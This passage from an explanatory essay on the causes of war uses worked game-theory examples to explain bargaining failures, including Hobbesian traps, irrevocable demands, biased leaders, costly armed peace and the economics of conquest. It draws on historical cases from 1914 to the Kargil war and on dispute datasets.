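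But many weapons serve for both attack and defence. A fortress protects its garrison, but it also frees other troops to attack elsewhere. Governments may also misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage, and their choices depend on what they believe.

### A power that enforces promises

Hobbes's own solution was a ruler strong enough to make everyone keep the peace. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he writes that the punishment for breaking an agreement has to be greater than the benefit of breaking it. He thinks goodwill cannot replace that punishment. In chapter 17, he argues that a crowd of people who each follow their own judgement will quarrel about how to defend themselves, and will fight each other once they have no common enemy.

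Such a ruler would remove the trap. If a mediator proposed a binding treaty that kept the even split, every side in the example would sign it, including the hawks, because refusing would mean a war worth at most 0.22 to them. There would be peace even if A could dictate the terms. A would demand 0.78 of the territory, and B would accept the remaining 0.22 because it could expect no more from fighting.

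Fearon asks why a frightened state does not seek a deal. The deal it needs is a mutual promise not to attack, and no higher authority exists to enforce that promise. Any power that could punish a great power would also be dangerous to everyone else.

### Can repeated dealings replace a ruler?

Hobbes partly answers this in chapter 15, where he argues against a character called the Foole. The Foole says it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever one gains by it, especially if the gain is large enough that one need no longer fear other people. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. Someone who openly says it is reasonable to cheat his allies can join or stay in a group only if its members misjudge him, and he cannot count on that. If he does gain by cheating, he does so by luck, which doesn't make his choice reasonable.

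But Hobbes limits this reply to cases where the other party has already kept its side of the bargain or some power can force it to. He does not say that anyone should go first without such security, which two frightened states would have to do.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod was more hopeful about cooperation without a ruler. Around 1980, he held tournaments in which computer programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The winner was tit for tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod saw similar behaviour in the trenches of the First World War, where units that faced each other for weeks often avoided shooting to kill as long as the enemy did the same.

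This kind of cooperation requires the players to care enough about the future. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side gets 3 per round if both hold back and 1 if both attack, and a side that attacks alone gets 5. Suppose each side holds back until the other attacks, then always attacks. With a discount factor of δ, each side faces the following choice.

- Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − δ).
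- Attacking now is worth 5 this round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good as attacking if δ is 1/2 or more. In general, δ must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from attacking alone, R the payoff when both hold back and P the payoff when both attack. Tit for tat punishes less severely, so it requires more patience (a δ of at least 2/3 in this example).

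Patience makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. If everyone expects attacks in every round, attacking is still the best response. Schaefer and Sohn therefore conclude that the repeated game predicts neither war nor peace. Cooperation can also collapse if both sides know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish an attack in that round, so each side attacks, which removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Two players using tit for tat can also keep retaliating after a single accidental attack.

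The most serious difficulty for theories of war is that the victim may not survive to retaliate. Suppose that a surprise attack destroys the rival with probability k, after which the attacker gets 5 in every round. If the rival survives, both fight forever. Holding back now requires patience δ of at least 1/(2(1 − k)). This minimum is 0.67 when k is 0.25 and 0.83 when k is 0.4, and no amount of patience is enough once k reaches 0.5.

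The Foole had this kind of case in mind when he spoke of gains that put a person beyond the reach of others. Hobbes answers that nobody can reasonably expect such an attempt to succeed, and that a successful rebel teaches others to try the same. This reply is good if the attacker has many neighbours who can unite against it, but weaker if there are only two powers or if one blow could disarm everyone who might retaliate.

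### Was 1914 a Hobbesian trap?

The First World War is the most common example of a war that began from fear. Baliga and Sjöström quote the strategist Fred Iklé, who thought the powers mobilised and attacked mainly because each feared that "by waiting it would enable the enemy to strike a decisive blow first". Germany's war plan fits this description. Germany expected to fight both France and Russia, and planned to defeat France before the slower Russian army was ready. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on it two days later.

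The German historian Fritz Fischer argued instead that Germany wanted territory and commercial power. If so, its government was closer to a hawk than to a security-seeker, and the trap isn't needed to explain the war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility among several governments. Baliga and Sjöström take the dispute over Germany's aims as a sign of how hard it is to discern a government's true motives. The governments of 1914 had to judge those motives within a few weeks, without the archives that historians have had a century to study.

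The order of events also limits what the fear of a first strike can explain. The fighting began after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Austria-Hungary was not trying to forestall a Serbian invasion. German generals worried about how strong Russia would be in a few years, which is a motive for preventive war. Fear of acting too late more convincingly explains why a war in the Balkans spread across Europe in about a week.

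That fear rested partly on a mistake. Many generals expected whoever attacked to win quickly, but once the armies had dug in, defenders stopped most offensives for years. Governments that understood this in July 1914 would have had less to fear from waiting, so better military judgement might have reduced the pressure to attack first.

Even if 1914 counts as a preemptive war, few others do. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter reported finding only three preemptive wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. He suggested that governments often hold back because striking first would hurt them politically, as Bethmann Hollweg had feared in July 1914.

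## Can hard bargaining cause a war that neither side wants?

In a Hobbesian trap, two sides attack because they fear each other. Too little fear can also lead to war, when each government commits to a position it cannot back down from because it expects the other to give way.

### Why it can pay to be unable to retreat

In the 100-dollar example, both people would rather accept any split from 31–69 to 69–31 than go to war. Whatever one person asks for within that range, the other knows that the first would take less if necessary. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that a negotiator can solve this problem by giving up the freedom to take less.

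His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe $16,000 is the buyer's limit, so the buyer makes it his limit by signing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

A move like this is an irrevocable demand, one that the side making it cannot retreat from. It is almost the opposite of a commitment problem, which arises because a side can't bind itself. Governments make irrevocable demands by stirring up public opinion against any concession, or by sending negotiators whose instructions only an absent legislature can change.

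Intelligence is not always an advantage in this kind of bargaining. Schelling remarked that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. A threat of mutual destruction also fails against an opponent who is not intelligent enough to understand it.

### Bargaining by letter

Schelling next imagines a culture in which nobody can go back on an offer made with the words "cross my heart". If the buyer and the seller know each other's limits, whoever makes such an offer first gets the better price.

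Now suppose they have to bargain by letter. An offer binds its writer once signed, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer may sign a letter offering no more than $16,000 while the seller signs one demanding at least $19,000. The sale then fails, although neither lied or misjudged what the house was worth, and any price between the two would have suited both.

Soldiers can serve the same purpose as the letter. A government that occupies disputed land presents its rival with a fait accompli, and the rival must then accept the loss or fight. The Soviet Union did this in Eastern Europe after the Second World War. Baliga and Sjöström argue that the two blocs avoided a confrontation because the West conceded Eastern Europe and the Soviets conceded Western Europe, where the presence of American soldiers had put their country's reputation at stake. The danger of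 war is greater when both sides move into the same territory.

### A model of irrevocable demands

The economist Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's idea into a formal model in 1982, and Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen developed it further. In the version that Baliga and Sjöström present, each of two sides can challenge the existing division by trying to make an irrevocable demand for more. They decide simultaneously, and each attempt succeeds with probability q.

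An attempt to make a demand irrevocable can fail, because it works only if retreat would be intolerably humiliating, and that is hard to predict. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba but left 15,000 troops there. Schelling thought that whether this counted as a Soviet or an American defeat depended more on how people interpreted it than on the troops' military value.

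There are three possible results:

1. If neither attempt succeeds, the existing division stays in place.
2. If one succeeds, the other side must concede or fight.
3. If both succeed, the demands are incompatible and there is war.

Suppose each side holds half of a territory worth 1, has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 0.2 by fighting. War is then worth 0.3 to each. A successful challenger can demand 0.7, because its rival does no better by fighting than by accepting the remaining 0.3.

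Ellingsen and Miettinen found that if challenging costs very little, both sides will do it, so the chance of war is q², which is 25 percent when q is 0.5 and 81 percent when q is 0.9. Their earlier paper (2007) concluded that the only alternative to costly conflict was for one party to take the whole surplus.

The risk is lower if challenging, like attacking in the Hobbesian trap, brings each side a loss whose size only that side knows. Suppose this loss is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, q is 0.5, and h is the chance that the rival challenges.

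- A side gains from challenging only if its own attempt succeeds and its rival does not also become bound. The probability of this is 0.5(1 − 0.5h).
- The gain is then 0.2, the difference between 0.7 and 0.5. Challenging is therefore worth 0.1 − 0.05h on average, and a side challenges if its private cost is below that.
- Both sides reason in the same way, so h = (0.1 − 0.05h)/0.2, which gives h = 0.4.

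War requires both sides to challenge and both attempts to succeed, so its probability is 0.4² × 0.5², or 4 percent. If q were 0.9, each side would challenge about half the time and the chance of war would be 20 percent. War can therefore become much more likely when both sides get better at making their demands stick.

### Why not agree beforehand to stop?

With these numbers, each side expects about 0.476 from the game but would have 0.5 if nobody challenged, so both would gain, on average, from a ban on irrevocable demands. Baliga and Sjöström assume that the sides cannot agree on a ban because, as Schelling saw it, these tactics are part of bargaining itself. Negotiations over a ban would give each side another chance to act first, for example by occupying a valley while the delegates were talking.

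A ban would also be hard to enforce. If B kept its promise, A could gain 0.1 on average by challenging, before subtracting its private cost. Half of all sides have a private cost below 0.1, so half would break the ban.

Schelling noted that two parties who both fear a deadlock may agree to negotiate in secret, so that neither can publicly stake its reputation on a position. Secrecy can also make it easier to back down. In 1962 the United States promised privately to remove its missiles from Turkey, so President Kennedy did not have to defend that concession to voters.

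### How irrevocable are real demands?

Later theory suggests that if what each side would lose by backing down is limited and known to both, they will reach an efficient deal, and their demands will affect only who gets how much. Crawford instead assumed that only the side making a demand learns how much it would lose by withdrawing it. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that disagreement must then be possible if large losses are unlikely. In a later model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, demands lose their force over time, so the sides always agree eventually but waste time first.

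Familiarity may help too. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta assumes that "familiar bargainers" will not stick to a plan that both would rather renegotiate, and finds that they agree immediately.

Laboratory evidence is also more encouraging than the simplest model. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), 288 students in Jena bargained in pairs over 12 euros. One player proposed a division, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In some sessions, responders could first bind themselves to refuse anything below a chosen amount. A selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, but no responder did, and the average demand was about 6.4 euros. In other sessions, both players could bind themselves, and they mostly chose an even split. In the late rounds of both versions, nearly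 every pair reached agreement, while pairs in which neither player could bind themselves still often failed.

Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain these results. But the students had an obvious fair division to settle on, whereas rival governments often disagree about what division is fair. The proposers also had no selfish reason to bind themselves.

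### China and India, 1962

China and India had never jointly marked their border in the Himalayas. In 1958 and 1959 both countries began pushing troops into remote, mostly empty mountain areas. Mao Zedong was struggling with the results of collectivising agriculture, and many historians link his confrontational foreign policy to these troubles at home. Critics in India attacked the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, for befriending China while it repressed Tibet. He responded with a "forward policy" of setting up outposts in the disputed areas.

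After a serious clash near the Aksai Chin plateau, India hardened its position, and the two countries went to war in October 1962. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that neither country had wanted a war but neither could back down. Their conclusion fits the origins of the war better than its final stage, since China began the main fighting with a planned offensive. Baliga and Sjöström cite the China scholar John Garver, who thought Nehru might never have adopted the forward policy if China had offered him a few face-saving concessions on Tibetan autonomy.

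Governments that attempt conquest now usually make small seizures of this kind and try to avoid war, according to New Books Network's summary of Dan Altman's *Taking Territory* (2026). Altman studied 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, governments often started a war to take large territories. Since then, many wars have begun because the government that seized a small area misjudged how the victim would react.

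### Why a costlier war can be more likely

In the model, making war more destructive can lead both sides to challenge more often. Suppose each side would lose 0.4 by fighting instead of 0.2. War is then worth only 0.1 to each, so a successful challenger can demand 0.9. The gain from a successful challenge doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4, and the equation for h becomes h = (0.2 − 0.1h)/0.2, which gives h = 2/3. Each side now challenges 67 percent of the time instead of 40 percent, and the chance of war rises from 4 percent to about 11 percent.

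A more frightened opponent concedes more, so a challenger gains more. The greater harm from war does not make the challenger more cautious because, once its rival has made an irrevocable demand, the challenger gets 0.1 whether it concedes or fights. Having made its own demand therefore leaves it no worse off.

This changes when the damage a side would suffer from war exceeds half the value of the prize. That side would then rather give up the whole territory than fight, so a challenger has nothing more to demand. As war becomes more destructive, the loss from fighting keeps growing, while the loss from conceding stays at 0.5 or less.

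| Cost of war to each side | Share a challenger can demand | Chance that each side challenges | Chance of war | Average loss from war to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 22% | 1% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 40% | 4% | 0.008 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 67% | 11% | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 77% | 15% | 0.074 |
| 1 | 1 | 56% | 8% | 0.077 |
| 2 | 1 | 36% | 3% | 0.064 |
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 0.2% | 0.021 |

The table assumes that both sides behave alike. When war costs 1 or more, there are also equilibria in which one side always challenges and the other never does, so they never fight.

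Baliga and Sjöström prove that, in a closely related model, the risk rises and then falls, peaking when the cost of war plus any military advantage from moving first equals half the prize. The last column of the table gives the chance of war multiplied by its cost. This average damage is greater when war costs 10 than when it costs 0.2, even though war is much rarer.

### Do nuclear weapons keep the peace?

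The damage from a nuclear war would outweigh the value of almost any territory, which puts such a war far down the table. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the threat of this damage makes leaders so careful that the spread of nuclear weapons could make the world safer. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly.

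The past eighty years without a nuclear war rule out a very high yearly risk, but the risk could still have been high enough to worry about. If it had been 1 percent every year, the world would have had about a 45 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long. At 3 percent a year, the chance would have been about 9 percent.

Nuclear threats are also hard to believe, because carrying one out would be suicidal. Governments have therefore relied on brinkmanship, deliberately raising the risk of a war that nobody wants until the other side gives way. Suppose a government would lose 0.4 by giving way and 20 in a nuclear war. A step that carries a 1 percent risk of war means an average loss of 0.2, so it is worth taking if it will make the rival yield. But the rival can reason the same way. Ten such steps carry a nearly 10 percent chance of war, which means an average loss of about 1.9 for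 each side, far more than either would have lost by giving way at the start.

Leaders don't fully control these risks. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

### Small wars under the nuclear threshold

Some strategists think nuclear weapons prevent large wars but encourage small ones, because each side expects the other to tolerate a limited provocation rather than risk escalation. This is known as the stability–instability paradox. Baliga and Sjöström suggest it may explain the many provocations and proxy wars of the Cold War. During the Berlin crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that the city was not worth a war to the United States. Asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, he said no, "but you are the ones that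 have to cross a frontier".

Taken literally, the model predicts fewer challenges when war would be catastrophic. It can explain small provocations only if leaders think the provocations are unlikely to escalate. If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 10 and a border seizure has a 3 percent chance of causing one, the expected loss is 0.3, which is in the range where a greater loss encourages challenges.

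India and Pakistan provide evidence for both sides of this dispute. In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops secretly occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. Pakistan's planners seem to have expected India to accept the loss, but India fought for more than two months to recover the heights. India ordered its air force not to cross the line, which suggests that fear of escalation helped keep the war small. The two countries had already fought over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, before either had nuclear weapons, so they might have fought at Kargil anyway. In May 2025 they exchanged air, missile and drone strikes for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

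## When does someone gain from war despite its costs?

When Pakistani troops occupied the heights near Kargil, India had to fight or accept the loss. A country in that position can be right to fight even if the war leaves both sides worse off than a deal they could have made. Suppose A invades the disputed island without offering B anything. B gets nothing if it surrenders and expects 25 if it resists, so it should resist, though both would have done better with the 60–40 division. Fearon's theorem compares war with deals both sides could have accepted, not with surrender, so it does not imply that self-defence is a mistake.

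The theorem is less useful when the people who choose war prefer it to every deal on offer. That can happen if leaders do not suffer the war's losses, if staying at peace is expensive, or if someone wants something that only fighting can provide.

### Leaders who pay less than their share

The costly-lottery model treats a country as a single person. In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Jackson and Morelli instead let one decision maker, such as a monarch, a general or the median voter, choose for the country. They define political bias as the share of the gains from war this person would receive, divided by the share of the country's wealth he or she has at risk. A ruler who owns a tenth of the country's wealth and would keep three tenths of the spoils has a bias of 3, while an unbiased leader has a bias of 1.

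In their example, two equally strong countries each have wealth of 100. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country can expect to gain 0.5 × 40 = 20 and to lose 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30, so war makes it 10 poorer on average. A leader with bias B multiplies the gains by B, and so wants war if 20B is more than 30, which happens when B is above 1.5.

The other country can offer money to avoid war. Jackson and Morelli assume that a leader keeps the same share of a payment as of the spoils, so a payment t is worth Bt to the leader. The payment prevents war if Bt is at least 20B − 30, that is, if t is at least 20 − 30/B. A rival with an unbiased leader will pay up to 10, because it expects to lose that much by fighting.

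| Leader's bias | How the leader values war (20B − 30) | Payment needed to keep the peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 0 | Peace |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | Peace |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | Peace, at the most the rival will pay |
| 4 | 50 | 12.5 | War |

If both leaders have a bias of 3, neither will pay the other and war is unavoidable. Two unbiased leaders who can make binding promises always find a deal. Jackson and Morelli suggest this could explain why democracies rarely fight each other, if democratic leaders tend to be less biased than dictators. Two democracies with biased leaders could still go to war.

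A rival may be able to buy off a selfish ruler more easily than the model implies. Suppose the leader with a bias of 4 owns a tenth of the country's wealth and would keep four tenths of the spoils. War is then worth 0.4 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 5 to this leader. The rival expects to lose 10 from war, so it could prevent the war by paying the leader a private bribe of 6, which would leave both better off. But a leader who wants fame or power may have little use for the money, and one who gives up a national claim for cash may lose office.

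Citizens may also have reason to choose a biased leader, much as Schelling's house buyer had reason to make his bet. In the example, a country with a leader of bias 3 collects 10 from an unbiased rival without fighting. But circumstances may change after the choice. If the winner could take 60 instead of 40, this leader would demand about 17 but the rival would still pay only 10, so there would be war. A leader with a bias of 2 would keep the peace in both cases but would collect only 5 when the spoils are 40. On these numbers, citizens do better on average with the more warlike leader if the chance of the larger spoils is below 20 percent.

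There is good evidence that politicians care more about the costs of war when those costs reach their own families. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) compares the votes on conscription of US Congress members with draft-age sons and members with daughters of the same age, between 1917 and 1974. Those with sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, which had 58 percent support on average. Members became about 13 points more likely to support it once their youngest son was too old to serve. They had presumably not forgotten what they knew about the costs of war, so self-interest explains the change better than knowledge does.

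These votes were about who would have to serve, and often came after the country had gone to war. McGuirk and colleagues also found that members with sons were no less likely to side with pro-war colleagues on questions unrelated to the draft. So although the study shows that politicians shift the burdens of war onto others, we can't tell from it how many wars start because they do.

### Fighting to stay in office

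A leader may also fear a rival at home more than the enemy abroad. Powell models a country with two factions, where the one in power takes most of what the country has. Suppose the country can expect 40 from a war over territory worth 100, and the foreign rival would concede up to 60 to avoid it. The governing faction takes 80 percent of whatever the country gets, and the opposition takes 20 percent. The governing faction has a 90 percent chance of staying in power if the country fights and survives, but a 40 percent chance if the country settles.

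- By fighting, the faction can expect 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 percent of 40, or 29.6.
- By settling, it can expect 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44 percent of 60, or 26.4.

The governing faction therefore chooses war, although the country as a whole loses 20. The opposition would get 33.6 from the settlement and only 10.4 from the war, so it would promise the governing faction a larger share in return for peace. But once in power, the opposition would have no reason to keep that promise.

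A leader who will probably fall anyway may also gamble on war, since he has little more to lose from a defeat and a victory might save him. The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke called this "gambling for resurrection". A common example is Argentina's military government, which invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982 during an economic crisis and growing protests. It lost the war in June, and its leader, General Galtieri, fell within days. But the government had also expected Britain to accept the seizure, so the invasion was partly a failed attempt at a fait accompli.

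In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders were more likely to start conflicts when they were at risk of violent overthrow. They did not find this for leaders who risked only an ordinary loss of office. This makes sense if a leader who loses an election can retire comfortably, whereas one who falls in a coup may face prison or death. But countries prone to coups may differ in other ways that lead to conflict, so part of the pattern could have another cause.

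### When peace costs more than war

Most of the models so far include the losses from fighting but not the expense of staying ready to fight. Powell points out that a country may have to pay for deterrence every year, forever, while a victory would let it stop. In his model, war permanently destroys a fraction d of all resources, and the two sides spend fractions m₁ and m₂ on arms in peacetime. If the sides are very patient, at least one prefers war whenever d is less than m₁ + m₂. War is even more attractive if the attacker can arm for the attack while the other side is prepared only for ordinary deterrence.

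The same logic applies when the cost of war is a one-time loss. Suppose A and B are equally strong, and each has an income of 50 a year and spends 8 of it on deterring the other. A war would cost each side 100 once, and the winner would take the loser's income and stop arming.

| Discount factor | Value of armed peace to each side | Value of war to each side | Arms spending above which war is better |
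|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 420 | 400 | 10 a year |
| 0.95 | 840 | 900 | 5 a year |
| 0.98 | 2,100 | 2,400 | 2 a year |

For the middle row, peace is worth 20 × (50 − 8) = 840, and war is worth 0.5 × 20 × 100 − 100 = 900. Even if neither side discounted the future, spending 8 a year would take twelve and a half years to equal the war's cost of 100.

A disarmament treaty would be worth 1,000 to each side, more than either war or armed peace. War is therefore inefficient if the two sides can enforce such a treaty. If they cannot, both do better on average by fighting, and the usual claim that some available peace is better for everyone does not hold. Powell treats this as a commitment problem, though it requires no shift in power.

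President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. In a letter that Powell quotes, he told his secretary of state that the cost of permanent deterrence might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might then require the United States to start the war at the best moment. The rivalry ended in 1991 without a war between the two countries.

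The calculation in the table leaves out the chance that the rivalry ends peacefully. If that chance were 3 percent each year, the spending needed to justify war in the middle row would rise from 5 to about 7.9 a year. War would then have almost no advantage if spending were 8 a year.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, give another reason to fight now instead of sharing. If a side that does better today is also likely to do better tomorrow, the advantages of winning compound, and a side that settles gives up its chance at them. War can then be worthwhile even though both sides have complete information and would save resources in the short run by settling. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a related model in the laboratory and found, as Tingley had, that conflict became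 more likely as the future became more important.

Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, argues that these costs explain several real wars, and that some wars leave both sides better off, in expectation, than the peace they replaced. He counts three kinds of costly peace:

- Arming, which he thinks explains the Iraq War of 2003.
- Imposition, such as sanctions meant to change another government's policy. He uses this to explain the revolts inside Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991.
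- Predation, or taking tribute from a weaker party, which he thinks explains the American War of Independence.

The Iraq War also shows how much the choice between war and containment depends on the forecast of the war's cost. American troops stayed for more than eight years, much longer than the war's planners had expected. A government that compares the known yearly cost of containment with an optimistic guess about the cost of war will choose war too often.

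Arming does seem very expensive overall. In *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War*, Coe and Dalton (2023) compare military budgets with the harm done by wars, estimated from battle deaths and case studies, and conclude that arming costs more. This doesn't make fighting to save on arms a good idea, because some of that spending may prevent wars. A country that defeats one rival may also have to keep its army to deter the others.

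More fundamentally, most wars do not remove the rival. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended without a total military victory. Suppose war in the example removes one side with probability 0.36, the share of wars that ended in total victory, and otherwise returns both to armed peace. In the middle row of the table, war is then worth 0.36 × 1,000 + 0.64 × 840 − 100, or about 798, less than the 840 from peace. Each side would have to spend about 14 a year on arms, more than a quarter of its income, before war became the better choice. Governments that set out to destroy a rival may succeed more often than this, but few can be confident of it in advance.

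### Vengeance, glory and principle

Some people want something from war that a transfer of land or money cannot give them. In *Why We Fight* (2022), the economist Christopher Blattman calls such motives intangible incentives. His examples include vengeance, status, glory, and ideological principles that forbid compromise.

In the bargaining model, these motives offset part of the cost of war. A expected 45 from fighting for the island, and B would concede up to 75. If A also values revenge at 20, war is worth 65 to A, and the range of shares for A that both sides would accept shrinks from 45–75 to 65–75. If A values revenge at 40, war is worth 85 to A, which is more than B would concede, so no division can prevent war. In Blattman's account, intangible incentives usually narrow the range without eliminating it, which makes it easier for the other causes of war to eliminate what remains.

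Blattman draws on the political scientist Elisabeth Wood's research in El Salvador, where many peasants supported the rebels at great personal risk, though they could have shared in any land reform without helping. Wood found that outrage at the government's violence and pride in acting against it helped explain their choice. Blattman's evidence about glory comes from a study of German fighter pilots in the Second World War. When an official bulletin praised a pilot, his former comrades tried harder to match him, and the less skilled among them died more often.

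The evidence on peasants and pilots better explains why individuals take part in wars than why governments start them. A government can use its soldiers' desire for glory without sharing it. Leaders can also encourage hatred that later prevents them from making peace. The public's motives are then partly a result of the leaders' own bias.

Principle is a plausible motive for the American Revolution, another of Blattman's examples. Colonists who thought Parliament had no right to tax them would not have been satisfied with a lower tax. Coe explains the same war by the costs of extracting tribute. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the colonists who objected to the taxes on principle would also have had to pay them.

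If A's revenge is worth 40, the two sides expect 85 and 25 from fighting, a total of 110. That is more than the whole island is worth, so no division of it can make both better off. But the war may still be inefficient because, as with sacred places, something other than land or money might satisfy A. If A wants the guilty to suffer, for example, a trial would cost much less than a war. War is efficient only if A values the fighting itself, or something else that no peaceful act can supply. Even then, calling the war efficient means counting the attacker's satisfaction in full, whether or not anyone should have it.

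### Does conquest pay?

The simplest reason to start a war is to get rich. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest could no longer enrich a modern nation.

1. Annexing a province changes its government but not who owns its farms and factories. The citizens of the conquering country do not become richer when their country gets bigger, just as Londoners would not gain if London annexed a neighbouring county.
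2. Confiscating the property instead would destroy much of its value. Modern wealth depends on credit, and banks in different countries lend to one another. A German army that looted the Bank of England would cause a financial panic that would also ruin German businesses.

He added that investors did not seem to think military power made a country's wealth safer. Belgium's 3 percent bonds sold for 96, while those of far more powerful Germany sold for 82.

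Angell argued that war was futile, though after 1914 many people remembered him as having said it was impossible. He thought war was likely as long as governments believed it was worthwhile, and he even opposed cutting Britain's military budget while other countries believed this. His claim is still stronger than the bargaining theory's, because he thought that even the winner would lose.

The political scientist Peter Liberman tested the claim in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), using cases such as the German occupation of Western Europe and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. He found that a ruthless conqueror could take much more from an industrial economy than it cost to keep control. Occupied France at first had to pay Germany 20 million marks a day, far more than the occupation cost. Modern economies may be easier to exploit than less developed ones, since railways and telephones help the police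 as well as business, and people with jobs and homes have a lot to lose by rebelling.

This is a strong reply to Angell's argument about confiscation, but Liberman compared the profits of occupation only with the cost of holding a country. That omits most of the expense, which includes the war that won the country and the alliance that the conquest provoked. Germany profited from France for less than five years. Later critics, such as Stephen Brooks, argued that conquest is less profitable when wealth depends on skilled people who can leave and on production spread over many countries. These problems matter less to a conqueror who wants oil or farmland.

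Conquest may also look attractive to a country that cannot rely on trade. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) models a weak challenger and a strong hegemon that controls access to resources or markets. Suppose the challenger could invest 100 to produce goods worth 200, but is too weak to stop the hegemon from taking three quarters of the proceeds. It would get back only 50, so it does not invest, and the possible profit of 100 is lost. Now suppose it has a 25 percent chance of winning a war, after which it could invest and keep everything, and that fighting would cost it 10. War is then worth 15 to it on average, while peace is worth nothing. Both sides would gain if the hegemon could make a binding promise not to take the proceeds, but it has no way to do so.

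Preventive war usually tempts the declining side, but in this model the weak side may attack even if it is growing. Monteiro and Debs apply the model to Japan and Germany. Japan's economy grew from 15 percent of the size of America's in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940, and Germany's from 31 percent to 43 percent between 1929 and 1938. Both depended on resources that the United States controlled. Japan imported much of its oil from America, which cut off sales in July 1941 after Japan began advancing into Southeast Asia. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

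Some scholars think Japan's leaders were simply too optimistic. Monteiro and Debs argue that a weak country can rationally accept poor odds if peace offers it very little, though they don't claim that economics was the only cause. They explain persuasively why Japan felt trapped in the autumn of 1941, but less persuasively how it got into that position, since the embargo was a response to Japanese expansion and the war in China had already lasted four years.

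The German case fits less well. In November 1937, Hitler told his commanders that Germany needed more living space and that its relative strength would peak between 1943 and 1945. Powell cites this statement in discussing Britain's part in the war, but it also suggests that Hitler did not expect Germany to keep rising, regardless of how its share of output had changed since 1929. That would have given him an ordinary motive for preventive war. His wish for land in the East was also partly ideological, so better access to American loans and markets might not have changed his mind.

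After 1945, West Germany and Japan became rich through trade, without the empires their leaders had fought for. This supports Angell's view that a country does not need to own foreign resources to prosper from them. Monteiro and Debs would add that it must be able to rely on buying them, and they think institutions such as the World Trade Organization help by deterring powerful countries from singling out weaker ones.

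## How often do disputes end in war, and has that changed?

Bargaining can fail in many ways, but most disputes between rivals end without a war. The size of that majority depends on what counts as a dispute.

### Disputes between states

About 4 percent of militarized disputes between states have become wars, based on counts from the Correlates of War project. Its *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, a dataset researchers often use, lists roughly 2,500 disputes from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. The project also lists 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

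The number of disputes is uncertain. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* recommends removing 373 cases, almost 15 percent of the total, because they don't meet the project's rules. Some contain no military incident, and others belong to a larger dispute already on the list. Without them, the share of disputes that became wars rises to about 4.5 percent.

The share of disputes that are wars has also varied a lot over time. According to *Uncertainty*, a chapter of an online textbook, nearly a quarter of the disputes in the worst decade were wars, but the share was much smaller in many decades. Disputes that lasted a year or more were very rare, and in most decades the majority of disputes caused no deaths. Vasquez notes that earlier research found that disputes over territory were more likely to become wars than disputes over policy or over who governs a country.

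Some researchers try to exclude trivial cases by keeping only disputes in which soldiers died. *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts!*, a note from the University of Alabama, gives good reasons not to. This rule would exclude the Cuban missile crisis, for which the data record no military deaths, but keep a 1965 clash between Turkish and Syrian forces over a stray herd of sheep, because two Turks died. The death toll is missing for more than 280 disputes, at least eleven of which were wars.

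International crises are a narrower category than disputes. The International Crisis Behavior project counts a crisis only if leaders see a threat to basic values, have limited time to respond and think fighting has become more likely. This definition excludes minor disputes, and for that reason alone a larger share of crises than of disputes should end in war.

### Neighbouring ethnic groups

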